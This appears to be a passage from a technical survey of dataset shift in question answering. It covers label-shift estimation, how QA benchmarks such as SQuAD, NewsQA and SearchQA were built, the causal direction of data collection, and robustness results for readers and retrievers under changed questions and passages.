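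Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with two classes. They trained a small neural network on 500 examples of each class, then tested it on sets in which the first class made up from 10% to 90% of the examples. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix 18.1%. Correcting for these estimates raised the network's accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% with EM and 93.1% with the confusion matrix, close to the 94.0% it reached with the true share. On medical records of diabetes, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3% with EM and 74.4% with the confusion matrix. When the share had not changed, correcting for the estimated prior lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%, so they recommend correcting only after a statistical test shows that the prior has changed.

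*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) reports that more recent comparisons also favour EM, provided that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match the true probabilities. EM needs this for every class, not just the top prediction. The paper proposes a method with a weaker calibration requirement, which first counts the model's confident predictions and then updates the prior one example at a time. This method beat EM on two sets of small images.

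Saerens et al. and Lipton et al. produced the shifts in their experiments by changing how many examples they drew from each class. This keeps p(x|y) fixed by construction, so the results don't show how well the methods work when p(x|y) changes.

### When the rule has changed

Suppose the share of "who" questions with short answers falls from 90% to 40% and nothing else changes, as in the label shift case of the previous section. Since p(x) is unchanged, the model makes the same predictions in the same proportions, so both estimators return the old prior of 78%, although the true share of short answers is now 38%. All the multipliers are therefore 1, and the score stays at 0.46.

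Even with the true prior of 38%, the formula gives a corrected probability of 0.61 for a short answer to a "who" question, while the true value is 0.40. The formula changes the odds by the same factor for all questions, but this change affected "who" questions and not "why" questions.

The correction can lower the score under covariate shift. Suppose "who" questions fall to 45% of the total and the rule stays the same. The uncorrected model scores 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.79, which is the best possible. But both estimators attribute the drop in "who" questions to short answers becoming rare, and they estimate the share of short answers at 15% when it is really 57%. The corrected model then gives long answers to every question and scores 0.43.

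Sometimes the estimate is visibly wrong. If "who" questions fall to 20%, black-box shift estimation puts the share of short answers at −29%. Damke and Hüllermeier mention two possible reasons for such impossible values, a violated assumption and a small sample. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero.

They also suggest weighting the source examples by the estimated multipliers and checking whether their inputs then resemble the target's. In the who/why example this check is useless, because any share of "who" questions between 36% and 92% fits some prior perfectly. Real questions differ in many more ways, which makes the check more informative, but it still cannot detect a change of rule that does not affect p(x).

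Tasche studies targets that combine covariate shift and prior probability shift, in which p_t(x,y) = p_s(x,y) h(x) g(y) for some functions h of the input and g of the output. Unlabelled target questions do not determine h and g without further constraints. A fall in "who" questions to 45% could come from a change in the prior alone, in which case 15% of answers are short, or from covariate shift alone, in which case 57% are. Many combinations of the two could also produce it.

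## Which parts of an example are input and which are output

The who/why example had one input and one output. A question-answering example has three parts, a question q, a context c and an answer a, so applying the scheme requires choosing which parts are the input x and which are the output y. Dua and colleagues, who applied the four-way scheme to open-domain question answering, treated the question and context together as the input and the answer as the output, so p(x) is p(q,c) and p(y|x) is p(a|q,c). With a different choice of input and output, the same change in the data can be a different type of shift.

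### One source and seven targets

The source data combines Wikipedia questions from Natural Questions and BoolQ with fill-in-the-blank questions, known as cloze questions. Each cloze question is the Wikipedia sentence most similar to a question and answer from Natural Questions, with the answer replaced by a blank. Some of the target datasets consist of cloze questions, so a reader model trained without any would have faced a new format as well as a new subject. In early experiments the cloze questions made the retriever worse, so only the reader model was trained on them.

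The table lists the seven targets, with the rounded sizes that Dua and colleagues give and shortened examples.

| Target | Kind of question | Text to search | Questions | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | Biomedical | PubMed abstracts | 5,000 | 30 million | Which disease involves Lewy bodies? (Parkinson's disease) |
| CliCR | Cloze, on patients' case reports | PubMed abstracts | 90,000 | 30 million | ___ is a known cause of koilonychia (high altitude exposure) |
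| Quasar-S | Cloze, on software | Stack Overflow | 30,000 | 1.5 million | SCIP solves mixed integer ___ problems (linear-programming) |
| Quasar-T | Trivia | Listed as Reddit | 30,000 | 2 million | Lockjaw is another name for which disease? (tetanus) |
| NewsQA | On news stories | CNN and Daily Mail | 70,000 | 0.5 million | Where was Forrest killed? (in southwest Atlanta, Georgia) |
| SearchQA | *Jeopardy!* clues | Wikipedia | 70,000 | 20 million | In Spain in 1959, he wrote about rival bullfighters (Hemingway) |
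| COLIEE | Yes/no, on Japanese law | Statutes in English | 886 | 1,000 | Is it true that a person under duress may rescind only if the other party knew? (no) |

Quasar-S, Quasar-T and SearchQA were already open-domain datasets, and Dua and colleagues used them as published. For BioASQ they supplied a collection of PubMed abstracts. The original COLIEE task was to decide whether a statute entails a statement, and they turned each statement into a yes/no question. CliCR and NewsQA were reading-comprehension datasets in which every question came with its own document. They removed that document and had a retriever search a large collection.

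Removing the document changes the input a good deal. Šuster and Daelemans (2018) built *CliCR* from 11,846 case reports, each with a short list of learning points. They blanked out a medical term in a learning point to make the question and used the rest of the report as the passage. In one question, doctors should taper steroids carefully to avoid ___. The answer is "relapse", because the report is about a patient recovering from tuberculosis. Without the report, someone could reasonably answer "adrenal insufficiency", a well-known danger of stopping steroids too quickly.

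NewsQA has the same problem. One of its questions asks when the findings were published, and the answer is "Thursday". A reader with the right article can tell which findings the question refers to, but a system searching half a million documents can't. Dua and colleagues also tested a language model with 540 billion parameters on the questions without giving it any passages. It reached an F1 of 8.7 on NewsQA and 61.5 on SearchQA, whose quiz clues have to make sense on their own.

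*Quasar* (Dhingra, Mazaitis and Cohen, 2017) took the trivia questions for Quasar-T from a list that a Reddit user had gathered from various sources, and the passages from ClueWeb09, a crawl of about a billion web pages, so Quasar-T has little to do with Reddit. For Quasar-S, it took the definitions of Stack Overflow's tags and blanked out the names of other tags, so every answer is one of 4,874 tags. SearchQA's passages were originally Google search snippets, about 50 for each question.

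### Five orders of construction

SQuAD's question writers started from a paragraph, chose something in it to ask about, and then wrote the question. In Natural Questions, the question came first, and the passage and answer were added later. Generated data often starts with the answer, as when Dua and colleagues built questions around sampled entities.

Each order has a natural factorisation of the joint distribution p(q,c,a), with one factor for each step. NewsQA and SearchQA add two more orders.

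| Order | Dataset | Factorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, answer, question | SQuAD | p(c) p(a\|c) p(q\|a,c) |
| Question, passage, answer | Natural Questions | p(q) p(c\|q) p(a\|q,c) |
| Answer, passage, question | Generated questions | p(a) p(c\|a) p(q\|a,c) |
| Passage, question, answer | NewsQA | p(c) p(q\|c) p(a\|q,c) |
| Question with answer, passage | SearchQA | p(q,a) p(c\|q) |

The chain rule of probability allows any dataset to be written in any order, so p(a|q,c) exists for all of them. But it matches a real step only in Natural Questions and NewsQA, where an annotator received a question with a text and marked the answer. In SQuAD it has to be worked out with Bayes' theorem:

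p(a|q,c) = p(a|c) p(q|a,c) / p(q|c).

If question writers start to ask about different things, p(a|c) changes, and if they start to word their questions differently, p(q|a,c) changes. Either change can alter p(a|q,c), even though nobody has changed their mind about which answers are right.

SearchQA differs from the other benchmarks. In *SearchQA*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) took more than 140,000 question-answer pairs from an archive of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and sent only the questions to Google. The snippets for a question therefore can't have influenced which answer counts as right, so p(a|q,c) = p(a|q). The only exception comes from cleaning, when they dropped every pair whose answer did not appear in its snippets.

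The same is true of any open-domain test with a fixed collection. The reference answer exists before the retriever runs, and the passages depend only on the question, the collection and the retriever, so within one such dataset the passages add no information about the answer beyond what the question gives. The distinction between p(a|q,c) and p(a|q) matters when the same question can be paired with different passages, for example because the collection has changed.

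### Causal and anticausal datasets

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, argue that whether people produce an example's input or output first should affect how well a model adapts to new data. If people produce the output in response to the input, the input causes the output, and predicting the output is causal learning. If the output comes first, the model has to infer a cause from its effect, which is anticausal learning. Jin and colleagues class question answering as causal on Natural Questions and anticausal on SQuAD.

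Jin and colleagues base their argument on the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, the process that produces a cause and the process that turns it into an effect share no information, so one can change without the other. If a stranger answers someone's question, replacing the asker does not affect how the stranger answers, so the result is at most covariate shift. The principle gives no such reason to expect p(y|x) to stay the same in the anticausal direction. They concede that the principle holds only approximately, since a teacher may word a question to suit the pupil who has to answer it.

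"Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters" tests the principle that the process producing a cause shares no information with the process producing its effect. If the principle holds for translation, describing the original texts first and then the translations given the originals should take fewer bits than the reverse order. This was true in five of the six collections of translations tested. The paper also compiles published results on domain adaptation, meaning further training on a small labelled set from the target domain. The average gain was 5.18 points across 22 results on causal tasks and 1.26 points across 11 results on anticausal tasks (p = 0.023).

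This is modest evidence about question answering. The results come from language tasks in general and vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.57 among the causal tasks. Jin and colleagues warn that researchers may have put more effort into some tasks than others, and that selection bias may have affected the published figures. The gains also came from labelled target data, which can help whether or not p(y|x) has changed, so a larger gain doesn't prove that p(y|x) stayed the same.

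Classing SQuAD as anticausal is also debatable. Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, treats a task as causal if people collected the input before anyone annotated the output. SQuAD's writers typed each question and then highlighted the answer, so the order of these steps makes the task causal by this definition. But the writers could see the paragraph and probably had the answer in mind while typing, and because one person did both, the two steps were hardly independent.

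In SQuAD, the passage came before the answer and the question came after it, so SQuAD is anticausal if x is the question alone. If x also includes the passage, as Dua and colleagues define it, x contains both a cause and an effect of y, and SQuAD is neither causal nor anticausal. Jin and colleagues leave inputs of this kind to future work.

NewsQA is easier to classify. Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *NewsQA*, showed one group of crowdworkers only the headline and summary points of a CNN article and asked them for questions. A second group received the questions with the full article and marked the answers or reported that there was none. The agreed verdict for 9.5% of the questions was that the article had no answer. Because the questioners did not know the answers and different people chose them, NewsQA gives the most reason of these datasets to expect that new questioners would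 leave p(a|q,c) unchanged.

### What is left of the type names

Moreno-Torres and colleagues define types of dataset shift partly by whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the inputs. Under their definitions, covariate shift can occur only where the inputs cause the labels, as when detecting credit card fraud from a customer's behaviour. Prior probability shift can occur only where the labels cause the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Concept shift can occur in both kinds of problem. It is a change in p(y|x) with p(x) fixed when inputs cause labels, and a change in p(x|y) with p(y) fixed when labels cause inputs.

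Read literally, these definitions rule out covariate shift for any dataset whose writers started from the answer. We can test whether this matters on a single passage. Suppose a news story reports that the boxer Vernon Forrest was killed in southwest Atlanta, Georgia, on July 25, and question writers choose an answer from it before wording a question.

- In the source they mostly ask where it happened, and in the target they mostly ask when.
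- In the target they still choose the same answers, but more of them write "In which city did Forrest die?" where most source writers wrote "Where was Forrest killed?" Both wordings occur in both datasets.
- "Where was Forrest killed?" has two acceptable answers, "southwest Atlanta, Georgia" and "Georgia". Three quarters of the source writers had the longer one in mind, and only a quarter of the target writers do. Whichever they have in mind, they are equally likely to write this question.

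| What changes | Name in Moreno-Torres and colleagues | Name in the four-way scheme |
|---|---|---|
| More questions about dates | Prior probability shift | Covariate shift |
| Different wording | Concept shift | Covariate shift |
| A different preferred answer | Prior probability shift | Label shift |

The four-way scheme gives a usable name in every row because it needs only the two joint distributions, not how they came about. In the first two rows, each question has one right answer, so p(a|q,c) is 0 or 1 and a change in the writers' habits can't affect it. In the last row, the question is ambiguous, and the share of examples with the longer answer falls from 75% to 25% for the same input.

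So we can still use the names, but we no longer have the same reason to expect one factor to change without the other. The effect on SQuAD is probably limited, because its annotators disagreed mostly over inessential words. A change of writers should rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one, but it could easily change how much of a phrase they highlight, which would affect both exact match and F1.

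### Readers, retrievers and closed-book models

For a closed-book model the input is the question alone, so the relevant conditional distribution is p(a|q). The two conditionals are related by an average over passages:

p(a|q) = Σ_c p(a|q,c) p(c|q).

The second factor is how often each passage accompanies the question. If it changes, p(a|q) can change even when p(a|q,c) is fixed. The same change can therefore be covariate shift for a model that sees the passage and label shift for one that doesn't.

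The answer to "Who is the UK prime minister?" changed on July 20, 2026, when Keir Starmer left office (*Keir Starmer's final speech as Prime Minister*, 2026) and Andy Burnham took over (Scripps News, *Andy Burnham officially takes over as Britain's prime minister*, 2026). Suppose somebody builds a dataset in the last week of July by pairing this question with news articles, and annotators take each answer from the paired article. In July, 60% of the articles predate the change and name Starmer, and the other 40% name Burnham. By December, 10% name Starmer and 90% name Burnham.

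An article that names Burnham has the answer "Burnham" in both months. A reader that copies the name from the article is right every time, in July and in December. For a closed-book model, the probability of the answer "Starmer" was

1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.6

in July, and it is 0.1 in December. If the model learned in July to answer "Starmer", its score falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The question has not changed at all, so this is pure label shift.

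The third case is the retriever, which takes a question and returns a passage, so its conditional distribution is p(c|q), the other factor in the sum. When newer articles become the right ones to return, the retriever's output changes, and so does the reader's input, because the reader is given those articles.

| System | Input | Output | Shift from July to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Question and article | Name | Covariate shift |
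| Retriever | Question | Article | Label shift |
| Closed-book model | Question | Name | Label shift |

The table could also classify the retriever differently. Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever scores pairs of questions and passages, so one could call the pair its input and relevance its output. New articles then create new inputs, and if the rule for relevance stays the same, this is covariate shift. If an article naming Starmer was relevant to a question in June but not in December, the same pair has a new label, and this is label shift or full shift. If the whole open-domain system counts as one model whose input is the question plus the entire collection, replacing the July collection with the December one changes only the input.

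These descriptions lead to different repairs. The reader needs no repair, and if the rule for relevance is the same, the retriever needs only an up-to-date collection. The closed-book model stores its answer in its parameters, so someone has to retrain it, edit it or put the new fact in the prompt. The type of shift therefore depends on the system as well as the two datasets, and the types that Dua and colleagues assign to their targets hold for a reader that receives passages.

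Even when the input includes the passage, newer articles leave p(a|q,c) unchanged only if the reference answers follow the articles. An annotator who reads a June article in June will answer "Starmer", but one who reads it in December and knows the news may answer "Burnham", which would give the same input two different answers. Datasets such as SQuAD and NewsQA avoid this by requiring the answer to be a span of the passage.

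The opposite can happen in SearchQA, where a quiz answer from 2015 stays in the dataset. Suppose a clue from that year asked for the prime minister, with "Cameron" as the reference answer, and researchers now let a retriever search new articles. The reader would correctly copy "Burnham" from the passage, and the scoring program would mark it wrong. Dunn and colleagues took their test questions from later years than their training questions to see how systems handle questions from the future. That is a fair test for questions with lasting answers, but the right answer to a question about the present depends on a date that the question doesn't mention.

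### Adding the domain, the task or the date to the input

Leaving the passage out of x can turn covariate shift into label shift, and adding something to x can do the reverse. Naming the product did this for the two reviews that contain "it doesn't run". Hupkes and colleagues call the added word or phrase an indicator, and describe adding one as one of the two main ways language researchers deal with label shift. The other is to train the model further on the new data, with new parameters if the set of labels has changed.

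The algebra is the same as for passages. With d for the indicator,

p(y|x) = Σ_d p(y|x,d) p(d|x).

If p(d|x) has changed and p(y|x,d) has not, the shift is label shift for a model given only x and covariate shift for a model given both x and d. Adding a date to the prime minister question likewise turns label shift into covariate shift. "Who was the UK prime minister on June 1, 2026?" and "Who was the UK prime minister on August 1, 2026?" are different inputs, and neither answer will change.

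Task indicators deal with a change in what the user wants done. In one of Hupkes and colleagues' examples, a sentence can be labelled negative when the task is to classify its sentiment and positive when the task is to detect toxic language. Stating the task in the prompt shows the model which label to give. Dua and colleagues did something similar with COLIEE, using the words "Is it true" to turn a bare legal statement into a yes-or-no question. They also used a kind of domain indicator when they asked a large language model to write training sentences. The prompt attributed the sentence to a doctor if the passage came from PubMed, to an engineer if it came from Stack Overflow and to a journalist if it came from the news.

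An indicator helps only if the model has learned what it means. A closed-book model whose training data ended in June 2026 gains little from the words "on August 1, 2026". It can detect that the date falls after its training data, which may be a reason to decline to answer, but nothing in its parameters points to Burnham. In the four-way scheme, the new input lies outside the support of the source, where p_s(y|x,d) is undefined. The method works best if the target's indicators also occur in the source, because the model has then been trained on labelled examples of each.

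The method can formally convert any label shift into a covariate shift. If the word "source" is added to every source input and "target" to every target input, no input has two conflicting answer distributions. But the two datasets then have no inputs in common, and the definitions don't imply that what the model learned from one applies to the other. An indicator such as a date, a subject or an instruction is more useful than the word "target" because the model may have seen it elsewhere, in pretraining or in other tasks, and learned how it affects the answer.

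## Covariate shift: when the questions or the passages change

Researchers can study covariate shift in question answering by changing p(q,c) with new questions or new passages. Keeping p(a|q,c) fixed is harder, because a new text or wording may also change which answer counts as right. A drop in score is therefore evidence about covariate shift only if there is separate evidence that p(a|q,c) stayed the same.

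### New passages, same way of writing questions

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated SQuAD's construction on four collections of text. These were Wikipedia articles that SQuAD had not used, New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The researchers obtained the original code from SQuAD's creators and gave crowdworkers the same instructions, interface, time limits and inflation-adjusted pay. They then ran more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard on the new questions without retraining them.

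The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 SQuAD training examples and comparing their answers with the reference answers. The table gives the average loss in F1 points relative to the original SQuAD.

| New test set | Loss, models | Loss, people |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
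| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The new Wikipedia set is the control, since only the sample of articles changed. Model scores fell little on it, so the copy of the pipeline was good. Human scores fell only 0.3 points more on Amazon product reviews than on the new Wikipedia set, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 1,000 questions per set.

The human result is evidence that the answering rule did not change. The researchers had learned from SQuAD what its answers look like, including how much of a phrase to highlight, and got no feedback on the new sets. If the crowdworkers had started accepting different answers for Amazon reviews, people applying SQuAD's rule would have lost points too.

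It also shows that the new questions were not much harder to answer, unlike the "why" questions in the who/why example. People scored 92.1 on Amazon, so the best possible score is at least that high. XLNet, the top model on SQuAD, scored 81.7 there, at least 10 points below the best possible score. By Tian's proof, a model with the correct p(a|q,c) would have scored those points, so XLNet must have learned a rule that gave the right answers on Wikipedia paragraphs but often failed on reviews.

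The human scores support the assumption that a single rule covers both kinds of text, but no experiment of this kind can prove it. People had read product reviews before, so their own "source" was broader than Wikipedia, and they may have adapted to small changes in convention without noticing. An average F1 can also hide a change that affects only a few questions. And since Wikipedia contains no first-person kitchen reviews, p_s(a|q,c) is, strictly speaking, undefined for those passages.

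Miller and colleagues tried to find out which change in the inputs lowered the scores. They sorted questions by answer type, measured each model's F1 on each type, and averaged the results in the proportions of the new test set. This is importance weighting applied to a score. It would have predicted the whole drop if nothing but the mix of answer types mattered, but it predicted only a small part. Sorting by how much the syntax of the question differs from that of the answer sentence did no better. Sorting by the kind of reasoning required explained almost nothing, even though questions that need world knowledge to match a paraphrase rose from 8% of a SQuAD sample to 19% on Amazon.

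The models date from 2016 to 2020, so the scores are now out of date. More recently, *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) replaced each passage in SQuAD and eight other datasets with a later, human-edited version of the same Wikipedia paragraph. It kept the original questions and answers, but only where the answer string still occurred in the revised text.

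Sixteen older reading-comprehension models lost at most 1.5% of their F1 when passages in the two versions of SQuAD were edited. Wu and colleagues then collected the questions that such models had failed after an edit and gave them to language models. On the harder set from the first SQuAD, GPT-4o fell from 93.2% to 85.9%, counting a response as right if it contained a reference answer. This set overstates the effect of ordinary edits because it consists of known failures. On seven other datasets without that selection, 13 language models lost an average of 3.9% of their score on BoolQ and 22.2% on DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic.

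Here the answering rule did not always stay the same. Annotators judged that people could still find the correct answer in 86% of 210 SQuAD cases where a reader model had gone from right to wrong. In the other 14%, the dataset pairs a new passage with an answer that the passage no longer supports. Checking that the answer string is present can't rule this out. The problem may be worse on DROP, because an editor who corrects one figure can change the result of a sum while the old result still appears elsewhere in the paragraph. Some of the 22.2% may therefore come from outdated reference answers.

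### Passages from other domains in the index

In open-domain question answering, the passages can change while the questions stay the same, because the collection grows. Dua and colleagues tested this by pooling the passages of all their domains into one index, so that a retriever looking for a Wikipedia passage also had to rule out medical abstracts, news stories and Stack Overflow posts. The table compares Acc@100 on each dataset's own collection and on the pooled index. Spider, a dense retriever, was the strongest on the source domain of the four they tested.

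| Questions | Spider, own | Spider, pooled | BM25, own | BM25, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 83.4 | 68.2 | 78.1 | 77.5 |
| SearchQA | 71.9 | 57.7 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| Quasar-T | 42.3 | 56.6 | 70.5 | 69.7 |
| Quasar-S | 54.7 | 62.8 | 83.1 | 84.7 |
| NewsQA | 9.6 | 12.1 | 51.3 | 37.5 |

Spider lost about 15 points on the two datasets whose answers come from Wikipedia. It gained on the two Quasar datasets, probably because the pooled index added Wikipedia passages that contained the answers, and Spider handles Wikipedia passages best.

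The reader lost much less. Its F1 on SearchQA rose from 30.5 to 33.1 with the pooled index, and its largest loss was 5.1 points, on NewsQA. But the reader used passages from BM25, not Spider. BM25 also improved slightly on SearchQA and lost 14 points on NewsQA, so the reader's score rose and fell with its retriever's. The experiment does not show that a reader would have lost as little with Spider's worse passages.

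Dua and colleagues examined 50 of Spider's errors and found two common causes. The first was that Spider returned too many short passages from the pooled index, which mixes long and short ones. Excluding passages of fewer than 50 words restored its original score. This is a clear case of covariate shift, because a passage's length has no bearing on whether it answers the question.

The second cause was words that refer to different things in different domains. One question asks what "plants of narora kakrapar tarapur" produce. These are nuclear power stations in India. In Wikipedia "plant" often means a power plant, while in PubMed it usually means a living organism. This is label shift if the retriever uses only the word "plant", because the most likely meaning changes with the collection, but covariate shift if it also uses the three place names, which make the meaning the same in any collection.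 Spider confused the two meanings even though the names were in its input.

The rule stayed fixed by definition for the retriever's score, since Acc@100 checks only for the answer string. It may not have stayed fixed for the reader. In the pooled index, the NewsQA question about "the findings" could match a medical abstract as well as a news story, and a reader that copied the right date from the abstract would be marked wrong.

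### New questions on the same passages

*NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) put 1,190 SQuAD questions through three interfaces that people use and left the passages unchanged. Annotators retyped the questions without seeing what they were typing, and read them aloud to Google's speech recognizer. For the third interface, Google Translate translated professional translations of the questions back into English. The table gives the F1 of two readers built on pretrained language models, with German as the foreign language.

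| Reader | Original | Retyped | Translated | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.7 | 81.8 | 80.0 | 67.1 |
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 73.6 |

The two readers scored almost the same on clean questions but 6.5 points apart on spoken ones, so their clean scores did not predict which would do better on spoken questions. Typing errors lowered scores the least, since only about half of the retyped questions differed from the originals.

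Some of this loss is plainly covariate shift. Speech recognizers usually leave out punctuation, and removing punctuation alone from the original questions lowered BERT's score by 5.1 points, though a missing question mark doesn't change the answer. But Ravichander and colleagues also examined 50 questions that BERT answered correctly in writing and wrongly after speech recognition. Of the transcripts, 28% were meaningless, another 12% contained invented names, and 10% had lost a name. In one example, a question about how many Panthers defense players made the Pro Bowl became one about Santa's defense players.

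The reference answer to such a question is still the answer to what the speaker asked, but the model sees only the transcript. Several different questions could have produced the same transcript, so even the best possible reader would sometimes be wrong. Part of the 17.6 points that BERT lost comes from this ambiguity and part from BERT's own weakness. Human scores on the same transcripts would separate the two, as human scores did for Miller and colleagues.

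*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) changed what the questions ask about, not just their wording. It used 24 templates to turn facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, into questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" The Wikipedia collection and the dense retriever were the same ones Karpukhin and colleagues had used. The dense retriever found an answer in its top 20 passages for 80.1% of Natural Questions but only 49.7% of the new questions, while BM25 rose from 64.4% to 72.0%. On birthplace questions, the dense retriever scored 25.4% and BM25 scored 75.3%.

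Sciavolino and colleagues separated the effect of new people and places in the questions from the effect of new question forms. The dense retriever did well on entities that are common in Wikipedia and much worse on rare ones. They then trained it further on up to 8,000 birthplace questions that shared no words with the test facts. Its score on birthplaces rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, so it could handle unknown names once it had seen that kind of question. Training on "What is the birthplace of" instead of "Where was ... born" worked equally well, so the retriever did not depend on the exact phrase.

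Most of the gain came from the network that encodes passages. Retraining that network alone gave 72.8%, while retraining only the network that encodes questions gave 45.4%. Before the extra training, the vectors for passages that answer birthplace questions were close together, so the retriever could hardly distinguish one person's biography from another's. But after training on birthplaces alone, the retriever's score on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%.

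The answering rule very probably held. Each question came from a fact that a sentence in Wikipedia supports, and a person's birthplace doesn't depend on which benchmark the question is in. Two people can share a name, and a reference answer may give the town where a passage gives the country, but such problems would also have hurt BM25, which did better on the new questions than on the old ones. BM25's score serves the same purpose as the human score on the Amazon reviews, because it shows that the answers could be found.

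### Rewordings and variants for recent models

More recent experiments give similar results for retrieval. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) measured how often retrievers put the relevant passages in their top five when the question was altered. On Natural Questions, the dense retriever BGE Base scored 64.6% with the original questions and 61.7% with a more formal tone. Its score fell to 55.1% when the questions contained redundant words, 51.6% when they were ambiguous, and 34.4% with the heavier of two levels of typing errors. Redundant words can reduce keyword search scores more, and on BioASQ they cut the score of one version of BM25 from 45.2% to 25.0%.

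A formal tone and redundant words don't change the answer, so those losses are covariate shift. An ambiguous question has several right answers, but the benchmark still accepts only the one that fitted the original question. The fall to 51.6% therefore partly reflects a target that has become harder or is wrongly marked.

*QE-RAG* (2025) simulated three kinds of typing and spelling errors in six datasets and found that correcting the question before the search recovered some of the lost performance. This is good evidence that the loss came from the inputs. *How You Ask Matters!* (2026) tested systems that decide for each question whether to search. Their accuracy fell on misspelled questions and on questions that people had reworded, with both keyword and dense retrievers.

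An average score can hide most of the effect of rewording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, rephrased questions from two tests of factual knowledge and two of mathematics and gave them to 13 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1. The models answered without random sampling, so any difference came from the wording. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points and never by more than 7.3. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original wordings and 37.4% on average over all wordings. But its grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) changed with the wording on 29.7% of these questions, and gains on some cancelled losses on others.

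Most of the paraphrases, but probably not all, kept the original meaning. Two automatic checks removed paraphrases that did not match the original, and annotators who reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs agreed that 92% to 98% of them asked exactly the same thing. But if 5% of paraphrases changed the meaning and each question had five, 23% of questions would have at least one bad paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues repeated the check with several stricter judges and reached the same conclusions, so wording probably accounts for most of the effect. Still, the share of questions with conflicting grades is an upper bound on the effect of wording.

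*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) runs a test of this kind on the strongest models of late 2026. It contains 136 families of four questions. Each family has a simple question that some earlier model had gotten wrong and three close variants, made by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times. The last column estimates how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly four times in a row.

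| Model | Single try | Whole family, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Changing the question explains only part of the gap between the columns. On average, about half of the shortfall in the last column comes from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. The input was identical on each try, so the cause can't be any kind of dataset shift. The original questions and their variants were also about equally hard. Among the 12 best models, consistency on originals and on variants differed by at most 4.5 points.

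Some variants were much harder than others, though. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It accounted for 78 failed tries, and the other three questions together accounted for 11. In 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked the changed detail and solved the familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. An altered riddle is a new input, but ordinary logic still determines its answer. A model that gives the textbook answer has learned to connect the riddle's wording with its solution, and that connection fails when the wording looks the same but the puzzle is different.

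Variants were supposed to preserve the logic of the task, though not always the answer. Of 251 families that people had found easy enough, the auditors threw out 115 because of ambiguity, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that had strayed from the original. People answered only the original questions, getting 90.8% right, so there is no human score for the variants. GPT-6.2 Astra's score partly makes up for this. It matched the reference answers on 97.8% of tries across originals and variants, so few of those answers can be inconsistent.

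The test is a limited measure of question answering. Its questions are not a natural sample, because each had to be one that an earlier model got wrong, and 316 of the 544 include an image. Misreading images accounted for 73% of wrong answers. On text-only families, the nine best models answered every question in a family correctly 83% to 97% of the time.

### New questions and new passages together

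Most real changes of domain affect both the questions and the passages. The largest comparison of this kind, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), tested more than 350 models, from 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. Four of the 15 were the sets that Miller and colleagues had built. The others included NewsQA, SearchQA, BioASQ, school textbook questions and English exams from China. Almost all the models did worse, on average, on the other datasets than on SQuAD.

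How well a model's SQuAD score predicted its average F1 on the other 15 datasets depended on which models were compared. The score was a good predictor among models adapted to SQuAD in the same way. Models of different architectures and sizes stayed close to the common trend, and two training methods designed to make models more robust did not help.

Language models that saw few or no SQuAD examples in their prompt, with no change to their parameters, scored higher on other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model prompted with examples by more than 10 points on SQuAD but only matched it on the other datasets, so SQuAD scores alone would have overrated the fine-tuned models. GPT-style models lost some of their advantage as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

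Miller and colleagues had found a similar regularity on their own four sets, where the SQuAD score accounted for 99% of the variation between models on new Wikipedia questions and 89% on Amazon reviews. The line for Amazon had a slope of 1.36, so a model one point better on SQuAD was about 1.36 points better on Amazon, and weaker models lost more. BiDAF, an early model, fell by 21.0 points, and a version of XLNet by 9.2. Individual models could still depart from the trend, as when the original XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 of exact match on the New York Times questions, where similar models lost little.

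Training on more kinds of data helped some models. Miller and colleagues also tested entries to a 2019 competition, which had been trained on six question-answering datasets. The best entries beat every SQuAD model on Reddit and Amazon, but many others stayed close to the linear trend.

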